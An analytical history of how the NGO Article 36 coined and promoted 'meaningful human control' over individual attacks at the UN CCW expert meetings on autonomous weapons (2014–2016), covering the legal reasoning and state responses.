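# Article 36 and "meaningful human control" at the UN expert meetings on autonomous weapons, 2014–2016

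## How the talks began and where the phrase came from

An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Between 2014 and 2016 governments held three meetings in Geneva to discuss such weapons. At all three, Article 36, a small British non-profit, argued that every individual attack must remain under "meaningful human control". Other campaigners, diplomats and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took up the phrase, but did not always mean the same thing by it.

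### The forum

The meetings took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. Protocol IV of 1995 banned blinding lasers before they came into use, a precedent that campaigners against autonomous weapons often cited. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can keep a subject off the programme or a sentence out of a final report. Thomas Nash, director of Article 36, complained to UNA-UK, a British association supporting the United Nations, that states wanting "a minimalist outcome" too often abused the consensus rule.

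Delegates at an informal meeting of experts hear presentations, make statements and ask questions, but they cannot negotiate a text. The parties did not create a more formal body, a Group of Governmental Experts, until December 2016. The chair writes the report of an informal meeting on his or her own responsibility. Mary Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, noted that delegations did not debate the first such report on autonomous weapons, because it was not a document that states endorsed. A phrase in a chair's report is therefore good evidence that delegates used it, but not that states agreed to it.

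Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to which Article 36 belongs. According to her account, NGOs at these meetings can sit behind their own nameplate, speak and ask questions in the plenary, hand out papers, and hold side events (briefings for delegates outside the official session). They have no part in the consensus, so Article 36 could propose wording to delegates but needed governments to repeat it.

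### The law on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and much of it consists of rules about attacks. Under the rule of distinction, fighters may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it proves unlawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, contains all three rules and defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence.

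Article 36 based its demand on that definition and set out its full reasoning in a background paper of April 2016. Article 57 of the protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. Under article 51 an attack must have a specific military objective, and under article 52 an object counts as one only if destroying it offers an advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 36 concluded that somebody must make a fresh judgement for each attack, and that a machine moving from one attack to the next unsupervised would skip that step. One attack may still include several shots at several objects, so the argument does not require a human decision for every round. It also does not show that the law already forbids autonomous weapons. Article 36 conceded in 2013 that existing rules neither explicitly ban them nor explicitly require meaningful human control.

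Two other pieces of law come up constantly in this debate. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, reproduced in the ICRC's casebook, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state carries out this weapons review itself. The Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, says that in cases treaties don't cover, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can forbid by itself, but it gives a legal basis to people who object to a machine deciding to kill, even if the machine aims well.

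### Article 36 and the coining of the phrase

The organisation took its name from the provision on weapons reviews. Nash and Richard Moyes founded it in 2011, according to the UIA yearbook entry *Article 36*. They had worked together on the campaign to ban cluster bombs and wanted to be free to take up any weapons issue. Moyes, the managing partner, told a UK parliamentary committee that he had started out in landmine clearance and bomb disposal. Laura Boillot dealt with the press and posted papers, and Maya Brehm spoke for the group at the United Nations.

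Article 36 has said that its March 2012 call for a ban on autonomous weapons was the first by an NGO. But in its review of that year's events, *Killer robots debate gets serious*, it acknowledged that it was building on the work of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars who had been pushing for a prohibition since 2009.

The term "human control" was also older than Article 36's phrase. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces it to a 2010 statement by experts whom the robot arms control committee had convened, and to a US directive of 2012. The earliest documented use of "meaningful human control" is in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a five-page paper on British policy. Boillot (2013) posted the text under the date 19 April, but an Article 36 press release,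 *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), gives the publication date as 23 April, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held its launch in London. UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining the phrase and cites the same paper. Heather Roff, who later worked with Moyes on the idea, credits him personally when looking back on it in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*.

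The phrase "meaningful human control" began as Article 36's correction to a British minister's promise. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed this and compared it with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. In the note, the ministry said it was "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports a target to one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry considered such firing "entirely legal" if the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. The promise and the note are compatible only if "human control" means very little. Article 36 observed that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, and that this alone is plainly not enough.

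A House of Commons debate in June 2013 showed that the gap was real. Another minister repeated Astor's pledge, then offered the reassurance that when defensive systems run in automatic mode, a person is always involved "in setting the parameters of any such mode" (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

Article 36 wanted three things before it would call control meaningful, and it left the list open:

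- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons why a particular object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that setting.
- A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

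Brehm went a little further in a *Presentation to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* on 28 June 2013. She said that such control requires "active cognitive participation" by a person in every individual attack, and enough time to deliberate on the target, its context and the likely effects. The time requirement is demanding, since some defensive systems already in service shoot down incoming missiles within seconds. Brehm did not say whether those systems would meet it.

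### Other wordings

The US government had its own wording before Article 36 did. On 21 November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls the first policy on fully autonomous weapons by any country. In *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"*, Benjamin Wittes (2012) quoted its central requirement that designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used.

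Although the two formulas sound alike, the American one is an instruction about design, and it lets the department decide what level of judgment is appropriate for each weapon. Article 36's formula applies to each attack, whatever the weapon. UNIDIR also considered "control" more precise than "judgment", which it found more passive. Article 36 objected mainly that the directive did not rule out autonomous weapons and let them apply non-lethal force. Roff later argued that the two positions are much the same in light of what the law requires. She may be right about the law, but a government that wants to keep its options open has an obvious reason to prefer "appropriate".

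Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, approached the issue from a human rights perspective. Special rapporteurs are independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council. On 30 May 2013, Heyns presented a report on "lethal autonomous robotics". He called for national moratoria on weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and for a high-level panel of experts. Unlike a moratorium on a type of machine, Article 36's phrase concerns what people do, so its users do not have to predict the technology.

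### The mandate of November 2013

Twenty states responded to Heyns, by Wareham's count, and several, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the CCW to deal with the subject. Britain told the Council that existing rules were sufficient. Nash called this position "meaningless and even disingenuous" in remarks published by UNA-UK. A government that opposed a ban risked little in a forum where it held a veto, which may help explain why supporters and opponents of a treaty could agree on the venue.

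Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador, was to chair the CCW's annual meeting on 14 and 15 November. The provisional agenda that the United Nations (2013) circulated had items on mines and compliance but none on autonomous weapons. The parties added the subject, and on 15 November they agreed that the chair would convene an informal meeting of experts from 13 to 16 May 2014. The decision required consensus, so a single objection would have blocked it. The experts would discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the chair would report "under his own responsibility". The mandate does not mention human control or a ban.

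Article 36 supplied the missing subject in a memorandum that it had written for delegates to the same meeting, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*. Its key question reads: "In the operation of AWS, what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?" (AWS stands for autonomous weapons systems.)

The question rests on two premises. Both appear in the memorandum, though Article 36 first numbered them as premises in its April 2016 paper. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Article 36 expected that no state would defend a weapon that roamed at will and killed people without reporting back. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, with no other information, does not control the attack. Together, the premises imply that some human control is necessary and that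 a human presence somewhere in the process is not enough to provide it, and Article 36 uses the word "meaningful" for the threshold that control must reach.

Hardly anyone would reject either premise, so they settle little. They exclude two extremes and leave open almost every weapon that armies have or are likely to want. The person at the button even meets one of the conditions Article 36 set in April 2013, since pressing the button is a positive action. But that person lacks information, and most of the memorandum concerns how a commander could have enough of it.

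Article 36 illustrated this with the sensor-fused munition, a weapon already in service. A commander chooses a target area shortly before launch. The munition then searches that area for an object that matches its programmed parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. The heat is a proxy indicator, a measurable feature used to identify a valid target, but tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines. The commander's control therefore depends on how the parameters are set, how large the area is and how long the search lasts. If the area is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there, but a larger area or longer search reduces that knowledge.

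Article 36 left open whether sensor-fused munitions pass the test. It asked states to explain how they ensure meaningful control over the weapons they already own, and doubted that a state unable to do so could vouch for future ones. Any government that answered would be describing a standard to which others could later hold it. According to Roff, Moyes said privately that the phrase was a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate a prohibition. Yet in its April 2013 paper, Article 36 had called for a positive obligation in international law. Such an obligation would need a definition, even if a phrase meant to start negotiations did not, and in November 2013 Article 36 had only the beginnings of one.

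### The ICRC's meeting of March 2014

The ICRC, which had first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, brought together government experts from 21 states and 13 independent experts in Geneva from 26 to 28 March 2014. China, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States took part. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014) includes a summary of the discussion but cautions that the points in the summary do not necessarily reflect a convergence of views.

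For the meeting, the ICRC defined autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in their "critical functions": acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The definition does not depend on whether a machine can navigate or land by itself. It also covers existing weapons, which other participants preferred to leave out by speaking only of "fully autonomous" systems that nobody had yet built. Speakers explained that weapons meeting the ICRC's definition were already in use under tight constraints. Most defended against rockets and missiles or attacked objects such as radar installations, and they operated at sea or away from populated areas. Exceptions included sentry weapons with autonomous modes that could fire on people. One speaker thought a weapon with full autonomy in selecting and attacking targets was already feasible for any user willing to accept a high rate of failures and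 accidents.

The ICRC reported recognition that people should keep control over selecting and attacking targets, but "less clarity" on what would make that control meaningful. One participant asked how meaningful supervision could be if the human had only an instant to intervene. Some participants thought existing IHL was sufficient, while others wanted an explicit ban or a new legal norm requiring and defining meaningful human control. The British speakers repeated that weapons would always be under human control. They explained that, for automated weapons already in service, this control could be seen as a human setting the parameters in advance, a reading Article 36 had rejected eleven months earlier.

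## May 2014: the first meeting takes up human control

Delegations from 87 countries met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) describes this as a record attendance. Outside experts opened sessions on technical, ethical, legal and military questions, and delegates responded. No session was devoted to human control, so Article 36 raised it from the floor, in a briefing paper and at lunchtime events.

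### Four requests to governments

On the first day Boillot (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, asked governments to do four things:

- Reaffirm that people must exercise meaningful human control over the use of weapons, and express concern about future weapons that could operate without it.
- Explain how they control the weapons they already have, especially those they call "automatic" or "semi-autonomous", and how this practice shapes their policy on future ones.
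- Explain how their national policies define "human control" or its equivalent, where they have such policies.
- Support an explicit prohibition, under IHL, of weapons that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks.

The word "reaffirm" implied that governments had already accepted the principle. Later that year, UNIDIR named only two governments with a stated policy requiring human control or judgment over autonomous weapons: the United Kingdom and the United States.

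Article 36's briefing paper for the meeting was more flexible about wording than its speech. The paper described the control as "meaningful (or sufficient or appropriate)" and listed several such adjectives as terms for the same or similar concepts. The US directive uses "appropriate", and Article 36 had criticised that directive a year earlier for failing to rule out autonomous weapons. Accepting the word as a near-synonym made it easier for the United States to agree but made it less clear what the group wanted. In its request for a prohibition, however, Article 36 used only "meaningful".

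### How two existing weapons find their targets

Most of the paper concerns weapons already in service. Article 36 described its November 2013 example, the sensor-fused munition, in more detail. The commander determines where the weapon searches by firing it, and the size of the search area depends on the model. The weapon detonates at the first match, and the explosion forms a projectile that strikes the object. After launch, the commander cannot control which object is struck.

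The second example, which was new, was Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that carries a millimetre-wave radar. While searching, it compares each radar return with a target signature in its memory, rejects returns that do not match, and continues until it finds a match or destroys itself. Its users can program it to ignore everything until it reaches a given point, or to accept targets only inside a designated box.

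With both weapons, people decide beforehand what will count as a target, and the weapon applies that description later. The description consists of proxy indicators, such as a heat or radar signature, which are a poor substitute for the legal category of a military objective. A school bus, for example, also has a warm engine. Tightening the parameters to exclude more civilian vehicles makes the weapon miss some tanks. Article 36 complained that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects might match the description, or what tests they had done to find out. It asked how a state without that knowledge could carry out a proper weapons review.

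Better sensors would solve only part of this problem. Even if the missile recognised a tank correctly every time, whether a strike was lawful would still depend on the military value of destroying that tank at that moment and on who was nearby. The target signature in the missile's memory contains neither fact, so a person has to know the place where the strike will happen.

Limits on area and time are meant to secure that knowledge. A commander's picture of an area goes out of date as vehicles and people move. Article 36 therefore distinguished the time between choosing the area and the attack from the time the weapon spends searching. If both are short, and the area is small and does not move, the commander can predict the effects, weigh the risk to civilians and, if necessary, suspend or cancel the attack. The option to suspend or cancel is hard to reconcile with the group's own example,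 the sensor-fused munition, because nobody can redirect it after launch and any cancellation must come before firing.

The Brimstone missile's record in Afghanistan supports both sides of the argument. Article 36 cited a Peace Research Institute Oslo briefing by N. Marsh, who reported that the missile's ability to select targets by itself was "ill-suited to contemporary operations" there. The rules of engagement required a person to monitor each engagement until impact, which led to more mechanisms for human oversight. The case supports Article 36's view that control depends on the setting and that armed forces can increase it. But Britain did so through its own rules of engagement, without a new treaty.

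UNIDIR later raised doubts about both kinds of limit. Armed forces have often used weapons in places and for purposes their designers did not intend, and a system with a time limit might restart whenever the period ran out. But UNIDIR also found precedents for time limits, such as the 1907 Hague rules on how long unanchored sea mines may stay active. Article 36 worried that claims of more sophisticated sensors would persuade governments to let weapons search ever wider areas for longer.

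### Moral reasoning and public conscience

If machines one day had more information about a target area than any commander, the argument from information might count in their favour. Nash (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, made an argument that would still hold in that case. (The web page also dates the remarks to 2015, but Wareham's record of the 2014 meeting includes them.) Nash began with the familiar point that the law requires human commanders to judge each attack, then said that compliance with distinction, proportionality and precaution was not enough. He argued that humanitarian and human rights law both rest on principles of humanity, which "can be seen to require deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings" over individual attacks. He concluded that states should prohibit weapons that do not allow such reasoning, and that they seemed to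 need a new legal instrument to make the requirement explicit.

Nash drew on Peter Asaro, a philosopher on the ethics panel, who argued that taking a life requires considering the life one is about to take, and that a machine cannot do this. The invited lawyers were less receptive. One of them, Nils Melzer, told delegates that the Martens clause, which arguments from humanity often rely on, is not a binding rule. The United States agreed that the clause alone does not prohibit any weapon. The ICRC replied that the International Court of Justice had found the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in technology. The court's finding gives the clause legal standing but does not settle whether the clause requires a person to reason about every attack.

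A more detailed objection appeared after the meeting in Just Security's *Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2014), whose writer said the views were personal and not necessarily those of the Australian defence department. The writer argued that a pilot may lawfully attack enemy tanks from 15,000 feet without knowing how many people are inside, so the moral difference between that pilot and an algorithm following the same rules seems small. The writer also imagined an autonomous weapon that discriminates better than one in human hands, though nobody meaningfully controls it. On this view, control is only one way to protect people, and banning such a weapon would put an implied requirement of control above the explicit duty to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.

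The pilot is a good counterexample if Nash meant that every attack today involves deep moral reflection, but a weaker one if he meant that somebody must be able to reflect and hold back. The more discriminating weapon was hypothetical in 2014. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the robot arms control committee, told the meeting that autonomous weapons had no reliable way to distinguish civilians from combatants. Even Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who defended them, supported a moratorium until people knew whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. Still, if someone built a more discriminating weapon, Nash's argument would exclude it even if more civilians died as a result, and he did not address that possibility.

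Article 36 also put its case at two of the four lunchtime side events in the programme of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014). On 14 May Maya Brehm joined Sharkey and other members of his committee on a panel about technical and operational concerns. According to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, she asked about human deliberation, which concerns every state, rather than advanced technology that perhaps only a few will own.

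The next day Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a member of Article 36's delegation, presented a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Fifty-five per cent opposed autonomous weapons, and nearly 40 per cent of all respondents were "strongly opposed". Ten per cent strongly favoured the weapons, 16 per cent somewhat favoured them, and 18 per cent were not sure. Article 36's briefing paper presented these last three figures as shares of the people who were not opposed, but they must be shares of the whole sample, because they add up to 99 with the 55 per cent. People with military ties were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most strongly opposed, though a sample of this size would normally include very few troops.

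Article 36 thought the survey data was relevant to the "dictates of the public conscience" in the Martens clause. The views of a majority of Americans are weak evidence for the conscience of humanity, and neither of the group's accounts quotes the survey question. Its wording could matter a great deal, since a person who pictures a robot hunting people in a city may answer differently from one who pictures a ship shooting down missiles. The United States rejected this kind of evidence altogether, arguing that the law would then change whenever public opinion did.

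### How governments responded

Article 36 reported that Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland had made strong statements about the need for human control over individual attacks. Wareham's summaries of their statements confirm that they supported human control, but none mentions individual attacks, the part of the formula that Article 36's legal argument depends on. Austria held that weapons without meaningful human control violate IHL, and called for a freeze on programmes to develop them. Germany and Croatia spoke of decisions over life and death. Norway described an autonomous weapon as one that searches for, identifies and attacks targets without any meaningful human control, and acknowledged that such control is already limited in some existing weapons. Switzerland saw broad consensus that every weapon needs some genuine form of human control, but asked what would make that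 control meaningful.

In Wareham's paraphrase, the United Kingdom said it was committed to human oversight and to "meaningful human control over all weapons". If the paraphrase is exact, British officials had added Article 36's word "meaningful" to the pledge Lord Astor made in 2013. The policy itself may not have changed, because a government can claim to control a weapon by designing it carefully. The British delegation also thought that an autonomous system unable to comply with the law in general might still be usable where no civilians were present, given a high level of human oversight.

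On the last day, the United States objected that "meaningful human control" did not sufficiently capture the full range of human activity in developing and using weapons. People choose a weapon's target criteria, test the weapon and decide where to deploy it, and in the American view the machine only matches its inputs against criteria that humans have set. One of Article 36's own examples partly supports this, since control over Brimstone begins with whoever programs the target signature. But an engineer who writes a signature cannot know which vehicles will be on a particular road years later. Design work can make a commander's judgement more reliable, but it does not replace that judgement. The US delegation itself acknowledged the risk of operating a system with primitive sensors in a cluttered environment.

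Israel suggested that people could restrict a system to specific territory, targets or tasks, and could program it to wait for human input when the situation was unclear. Article 36 saw limits of this kind as the minimum for control, but Israel saw them as reasons to assess each autonomous weapon case by case instead of assuming that none could be lawful.

Pakistan wanted a ban, so it distrusted the phrase "meaningful human control". It told the closing session that such a "vague" notion would not satisfy it as an alternative to a prohibition. India also called the notion vague. Boillot had in effect answered Pakistan on the first day, when she proposed a treaty that would create a positive obligation of control "and by doing so, prohibit" weapons without it. This logic is sound because a state that must keep every attack under meaningful control may not use a weapon that makes such control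 impossible. How many weapons the obligation would exclude depends on the threshold for meaningful control. If states decided that setting parameters in advance was enough, it would exclude almost nothing, and Pakistan's suspicion would be justified.

The ICRC neither endorsed nor opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Its opening statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), asked what the phrase meant, whether the required level of control was the same in all circumstances, and how states would put it into practice. The ICRC proposed that states look for answers in existing weapons with autonomy in their critical functions, and share their legal reviews of those weapons. This was close to Article 36's second request, but did not assume that the answers would lead to a ban. The ICRC also asked whether armed forces could do the same tasks by remote operation, in which case they might not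 need autonomy in most circumstances.

### "Common ground" and the chair's report

The campaign summed up the week in stronger terms than the chair did. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014), by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a campaign member, called the imperative of keeping meaningful human control "the primary point of common ground". Wareham used the same sentence in her September report, so the two accounts do not corroborate each other.

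The chair, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, wrote that many interventions had stressed that the notion of meaningful human control "could be useful to address the ...", while other delegations had said that it required further study. Article 36 quoted this passage from his draft, which delegates accepted with minimal edits. "Could be useful" presents the notion as worth discussing, which is well short of calling it an imperative. Simon-Michel also listed a pre-emptive ban as only one of several options, alongside exchanges of information, best practices and a moratorium on research.

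There is better evidence that states supported human control in general than that they supported the phrase "meaningful human control". Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the technical session, reported a "widespread understanding" that people should always keep some sort of human control, but no clear definition of what it should look like. Wareham wrote that most nations that spoke had highlighted meaningful human control, and named ten, including France and Mexico. In her summaries, France wanted humans to remain the sole decision-makers and Mexico wanted "a significant level of human control". Both positions are close to Article 36's, but she was counting support for human control in general as support for the phrase.

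In *Humanitarian arms control*, a review for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Grip relied on the states' own statements. They found general agreement that the talks were at a preliminary stage and that autonomous weapons must comply with IHL. They attributed the emphasis on meaningful human control to particular states, such as Austria, Germany and Sweden.

### The UNIDIR paper and the November mandate

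UNIDIR examined the phrase "meaningful human control" at length in a paper later in 2014. Moyes and Brehm of Article 36 had attended a meeting its researchers held on the subject in May, so the group had some part in the discussion behind the paper. The researchers noticed people repeating the phrase without the words "over individual attacks". Some meant control over a weapon system, and others meant control over its critical functions. Engineers might provide control over a system through reliable design, without any person approving each attack. A government could therefore accept the shortened phrase and still reject Article 36's demand.

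In its paper, UNIDIR saw advantages in the phrase "meaningful human control". Governments and the public can discuss it without technical expertise, and it leaves room for ethical as well as legal concerns. But military control covers several steps, from gathering intelligence to deciding to attack, and UNIDIR asked whether people needed meaningful control at each. It also asked how anyone could exercise control when an enemy jams communications, or when two advanced forces fight faster than humans can follow. UNIDIR left these questions to states.

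It also compared two other ways to frame the debate. One was to ask how predictably a weapon would comply with IHL. Engineers could at least partly test this before deployment, but the framing assumes that existing law already covers every relevant ethical concern. The other was to require human intent behind each lethal attack, which raises the question of whether the designer's, the programmer's or the commander's intent counts. UNIDIR thought that meaningful human control could include both, and that states did not necessarily have to define it precisely, since IHL already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". It called the concept "an approach" to discussing the weapons and denied that it was a solution.

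When the CCW parties met again in November, Boillot gave a fuller account of control at a campaign side event, in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (Boillot, 2014). Control would include predicting the outcome of an attack, using information about the military objective, the protected people and objects nearby, how the weapon detects and selects targets, and the weapon's effects. People would have to weigh this information, morally as well as legally, before deciding whether to attack. She asked states to acknowledge that existing law implies such a requirement, and to bring to the next meeting concrete examples of how they manage weapons that detect and engage targets.

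Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands and South Africa spoke in favour of meaningful human control in the official session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons* (2014). Russia doubted "the wisdom of continuing the discussion work on this topic" in a statement quoted by Boulanin and Grip. The United States supported further talks in its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014). Delegates spent part of the meeting discussing whether the talks should last four days or five and whether to have documentation. Human Rights Watch (2014) found this hard to reconcile with serious consideration of the matter, and pointed to a front-page *New York Times* story from the day before about advancing weapons technology, which included Brimstone as an example.

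The campaign had recommended a Group of Governmental Experts. The parties instead agreed to hold another informal meeting of up to five days in the week of 13 to 17 April 2015. They kept the 2013 description of the subject and again left human control out of the mandate.

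## April 2015: wider support and a dispute over vagueness

Human control was on the programme when delegates returned to Geneva on 13 April 2015. Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who had run the technical session a year earlier, now chaired the whole meeting. In January the campaign had asked him to include meaningful human control in every session. It came up formally in a session on the characteristics of autonomous weapons, where Brehm spoke as an invited expert in a personal capacity. Wareham counted 90 countries at the meeting, while *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Arms Control Today, 2015) gives 88.

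### How many states supported the phrase

Wareham reported that 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate expressed interest in "meaningful human control", and that many wanted it to be a central subject. She also said that two-thirds of the speakers referred to the need for "meaningful or effective or adequate" control. That is 21 or 22 states, so including the other adjectives added only three or four.

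Her footnote to the count names 19 states, one more than the total. The extra one is apparently Greece, which appears neither in her list of the day's speakers nor in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015). *Statement by Greece at the CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015), from the Permanent Mission of Greece in Geneva, comes from the law session two days later. The slip matters little, since Greece asked on the last day for more discussion of meaningful human control.

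The "interest" of the 18 listed states amounted at most to agreement on a topic. Switzerland is on the list, but on the second day it called meaningful human control "an ethical not legal issue" and said that adjectives such as "meaningful" and "appropriate" had no meaning by themselves. Ecuador, also on the list, wanted a ban, while the Netherlands supported weapons reviews. Poland is not on the list, but later in the week it called the concept a useful framework for discussion, without prejudice to the outcome.

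Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will wrote in *Towards a prohibition on autonomous weapons* that a majority of delegations clearly believed that the use of any weapon requires meaningful human control. The count does not support this, since eighteen states are about a fifth of those present. China had already warned the meeting not to assume that states which had not spoken were in favour. Arms Control Today, which was not part of the campaign, reported widespread agreement that control was important but no consensus on how to secure it.

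Russia's position changed the most. Five months earlier it had doubted whether the talks should continue. According to Wareham's summary, it now affirmed the "unacceptability of losing control" and said that the human factor should increase as weapons become more autonomous. But Russia still questioned the word "meaningful", and on the last day the only common element it could find was that everyone must obey IHL.

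### Article 36's week

Nash spoke at the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' lunchtime side event on the first day, alongside Wareham, the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch. According to the campaign's invitation, *Time for Swift Action*, they planned to present meaningful human control as a starting point for the many questions about these weapons. They also planned to discuss how hard it would be to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer accountable for unlawful acts that nobody could foresee.

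Article 36 brought a new briefing paper, *Killing by machine*, which argued that every individual attack needs meaningful human control. The paper explained that this control covers when, where and how people use weapons, what or whom they use them against, and the effects. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) quotes this explanation but defines meaningful human control as control over selecting and engaging targets, which the ICRC calls "critical functions". So even Human Rights Watch, a close ally of Article 36, left the individual attack out of its definition, as UNIDIR had noticed others doing in 2014.

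Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) contains the group's speeches. On 13 April Boillot observed that no delegation had argued for weapons without human control, "or with human control that is devoid of meaning", and said the meeting should therefore agree that meaningful human control is necessary. This test was easy to pass, because no government would describe its own control as devoid of meaning. On 15 April the group said that people who cannot demonstrate meaningful human control over a weapon should not develop or use it. On 17 April Boillot asked for an explicit requirement covering every attack and for international meetings dedicated to a prohibition. She named the Human Rights Council as another possible forum, which mattered because no single government can block a decision there.

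### What counts as one attack

The main legal addition in 2015 was a warning that autonomy "risks expanding the notion of an attack". Moyes developed the reasoning in the background paper of April 2016, starting from the premise that law is addressed to people. Article 36 argued that a machine programmed to fire at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle only carries out a process, though it may appear to obey a rule. The commander who expects that process to run, in Article 36's view, has to judge whether the attack is lawful.

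Article 36 read articles 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I as requiring the commander to make that judgement afresh for each attack, in the circumstances at the time. The group inferred that a machine may not set its own military objective. Programming the judgement into the machine beforehand would abandon the case-by-case approach these rules depend on.

All of this depends on the size of an attack, and the protocol sets no maximum area or duration. A commander might send out a weapon to destroy ten armoured vehicles. If they are together in a field that the commander has just observed, it is reasonable to treat the operation as one attack. If they are scattered over a province and the weapon searches for them for two days, the commander could still call it one attack and make one judgement at the start. The ninth vehicle might be parked beside a clinic by the time the weapon reaches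 it. Destroying that vehicle could be plainly excessive if judged alone, but acceptable if the commander weighs the total expected harm against the military value of all ten.

Article 36 feared that commanders would in this way move their legal judgements from the tactical level, where they consider particular strikes, towards the operational or strategic level. A person would still apply the rules, but too generally to protect anyone. In his speech on 15 April, Nash said that a user's control weakens when the search lasts longer, covers a wider area or uses broader proxy indicators, and when more people and objects in the surroundings match those indicators. The group had drawn limits on time and area from existing weapons in 2014, and it now used them to keep the legal unit small.

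William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, two of the three experts on the law panel, argued that existing law was sufficient and rejected both a ban and a moratorium. Britain saw "no reason to believe" that IHL could not cope with developments in automation. The U.S. Delegation (2015) said that any use of autonomous weapons would have to comply with applicable law, as with any other weapon. On this view, a commander who releases a weapon without knowing enough about what it will hit already breaks the rules on distinction and precaution, so a further rule about control would add nothing.

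Israel accepted much of the first step in Article 36's argument. It told the meeting that autonomous weapons "will not actually be making decisions or exercising judgment by themselves", because they operate as people have designed and programmed them. But it concluded that the human judgement used in development, testing, approval and the decision to deploy satisfies the law. The two sides therefore disagreed about when human judgement must be exercised. The words "at the time" in article 52 support Article 36's position, because a programmer cannot know what advantage a strike will offer months later. But every commander judges somewhat in advance, and the protocol does not specify how far in advance that judgement may be made.

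It does contain one limit on combining targets. Article 51 prohibits a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. That would prohibit some of the worst cases, but not a long search over open country with a few farms. Article 36 conceded that the law alone does not settle when a commander knows too little, and its example, a group of fighting vehicles spread over an ever wider area, was hypothetical. The argument shows that states could read "attack" too broadly without clearly breaking the text, but not that any state had done so. It supports agreeing on a limit more strongly than it supports the claim that one already exists.

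Greece asked what the legal basis for a prohibition would be if autonomous weapons could one day comply fully with IHL. It could think only of the Martens clause, which it doubted was enough, although it too was uncomfortable with handing life-and-death decisions to machines. Article 36 would reject the premise, since it holds that only people comply with law. But Greece's question could also be asked about a commander who could comply with IHL while using such a weapon. The answer would again depend on how much one judgement may cover.

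### "Too vague"

India said it had been sceptical of meaningful human control in 2014 and that "our doubts have deepened". According to Wareham's notes, India did not think the concept could stand alone and found its meaning, purpose and implications unclear. Pakistan was "equally confused". France called the concept "too vague" in the opening debate and again the next day, when it suggested that autonomy was more specific and that predictability might be a promising line of enquiry.

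The United States worried instead that "meaningful human control" could be worded ambiguously, or read so narrowly that it left out much of what people do to make a weapon safe and lawful. It preferred to speak of human judgement at every stage of development, acquisition and use. This term is no more exact than Article 36's, and it spreads the requirement over so many stages that none is clearly decisive. Delegates had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon either, so autonomy was not the firmer basis France had hoped for. India also complained about the missing definition.

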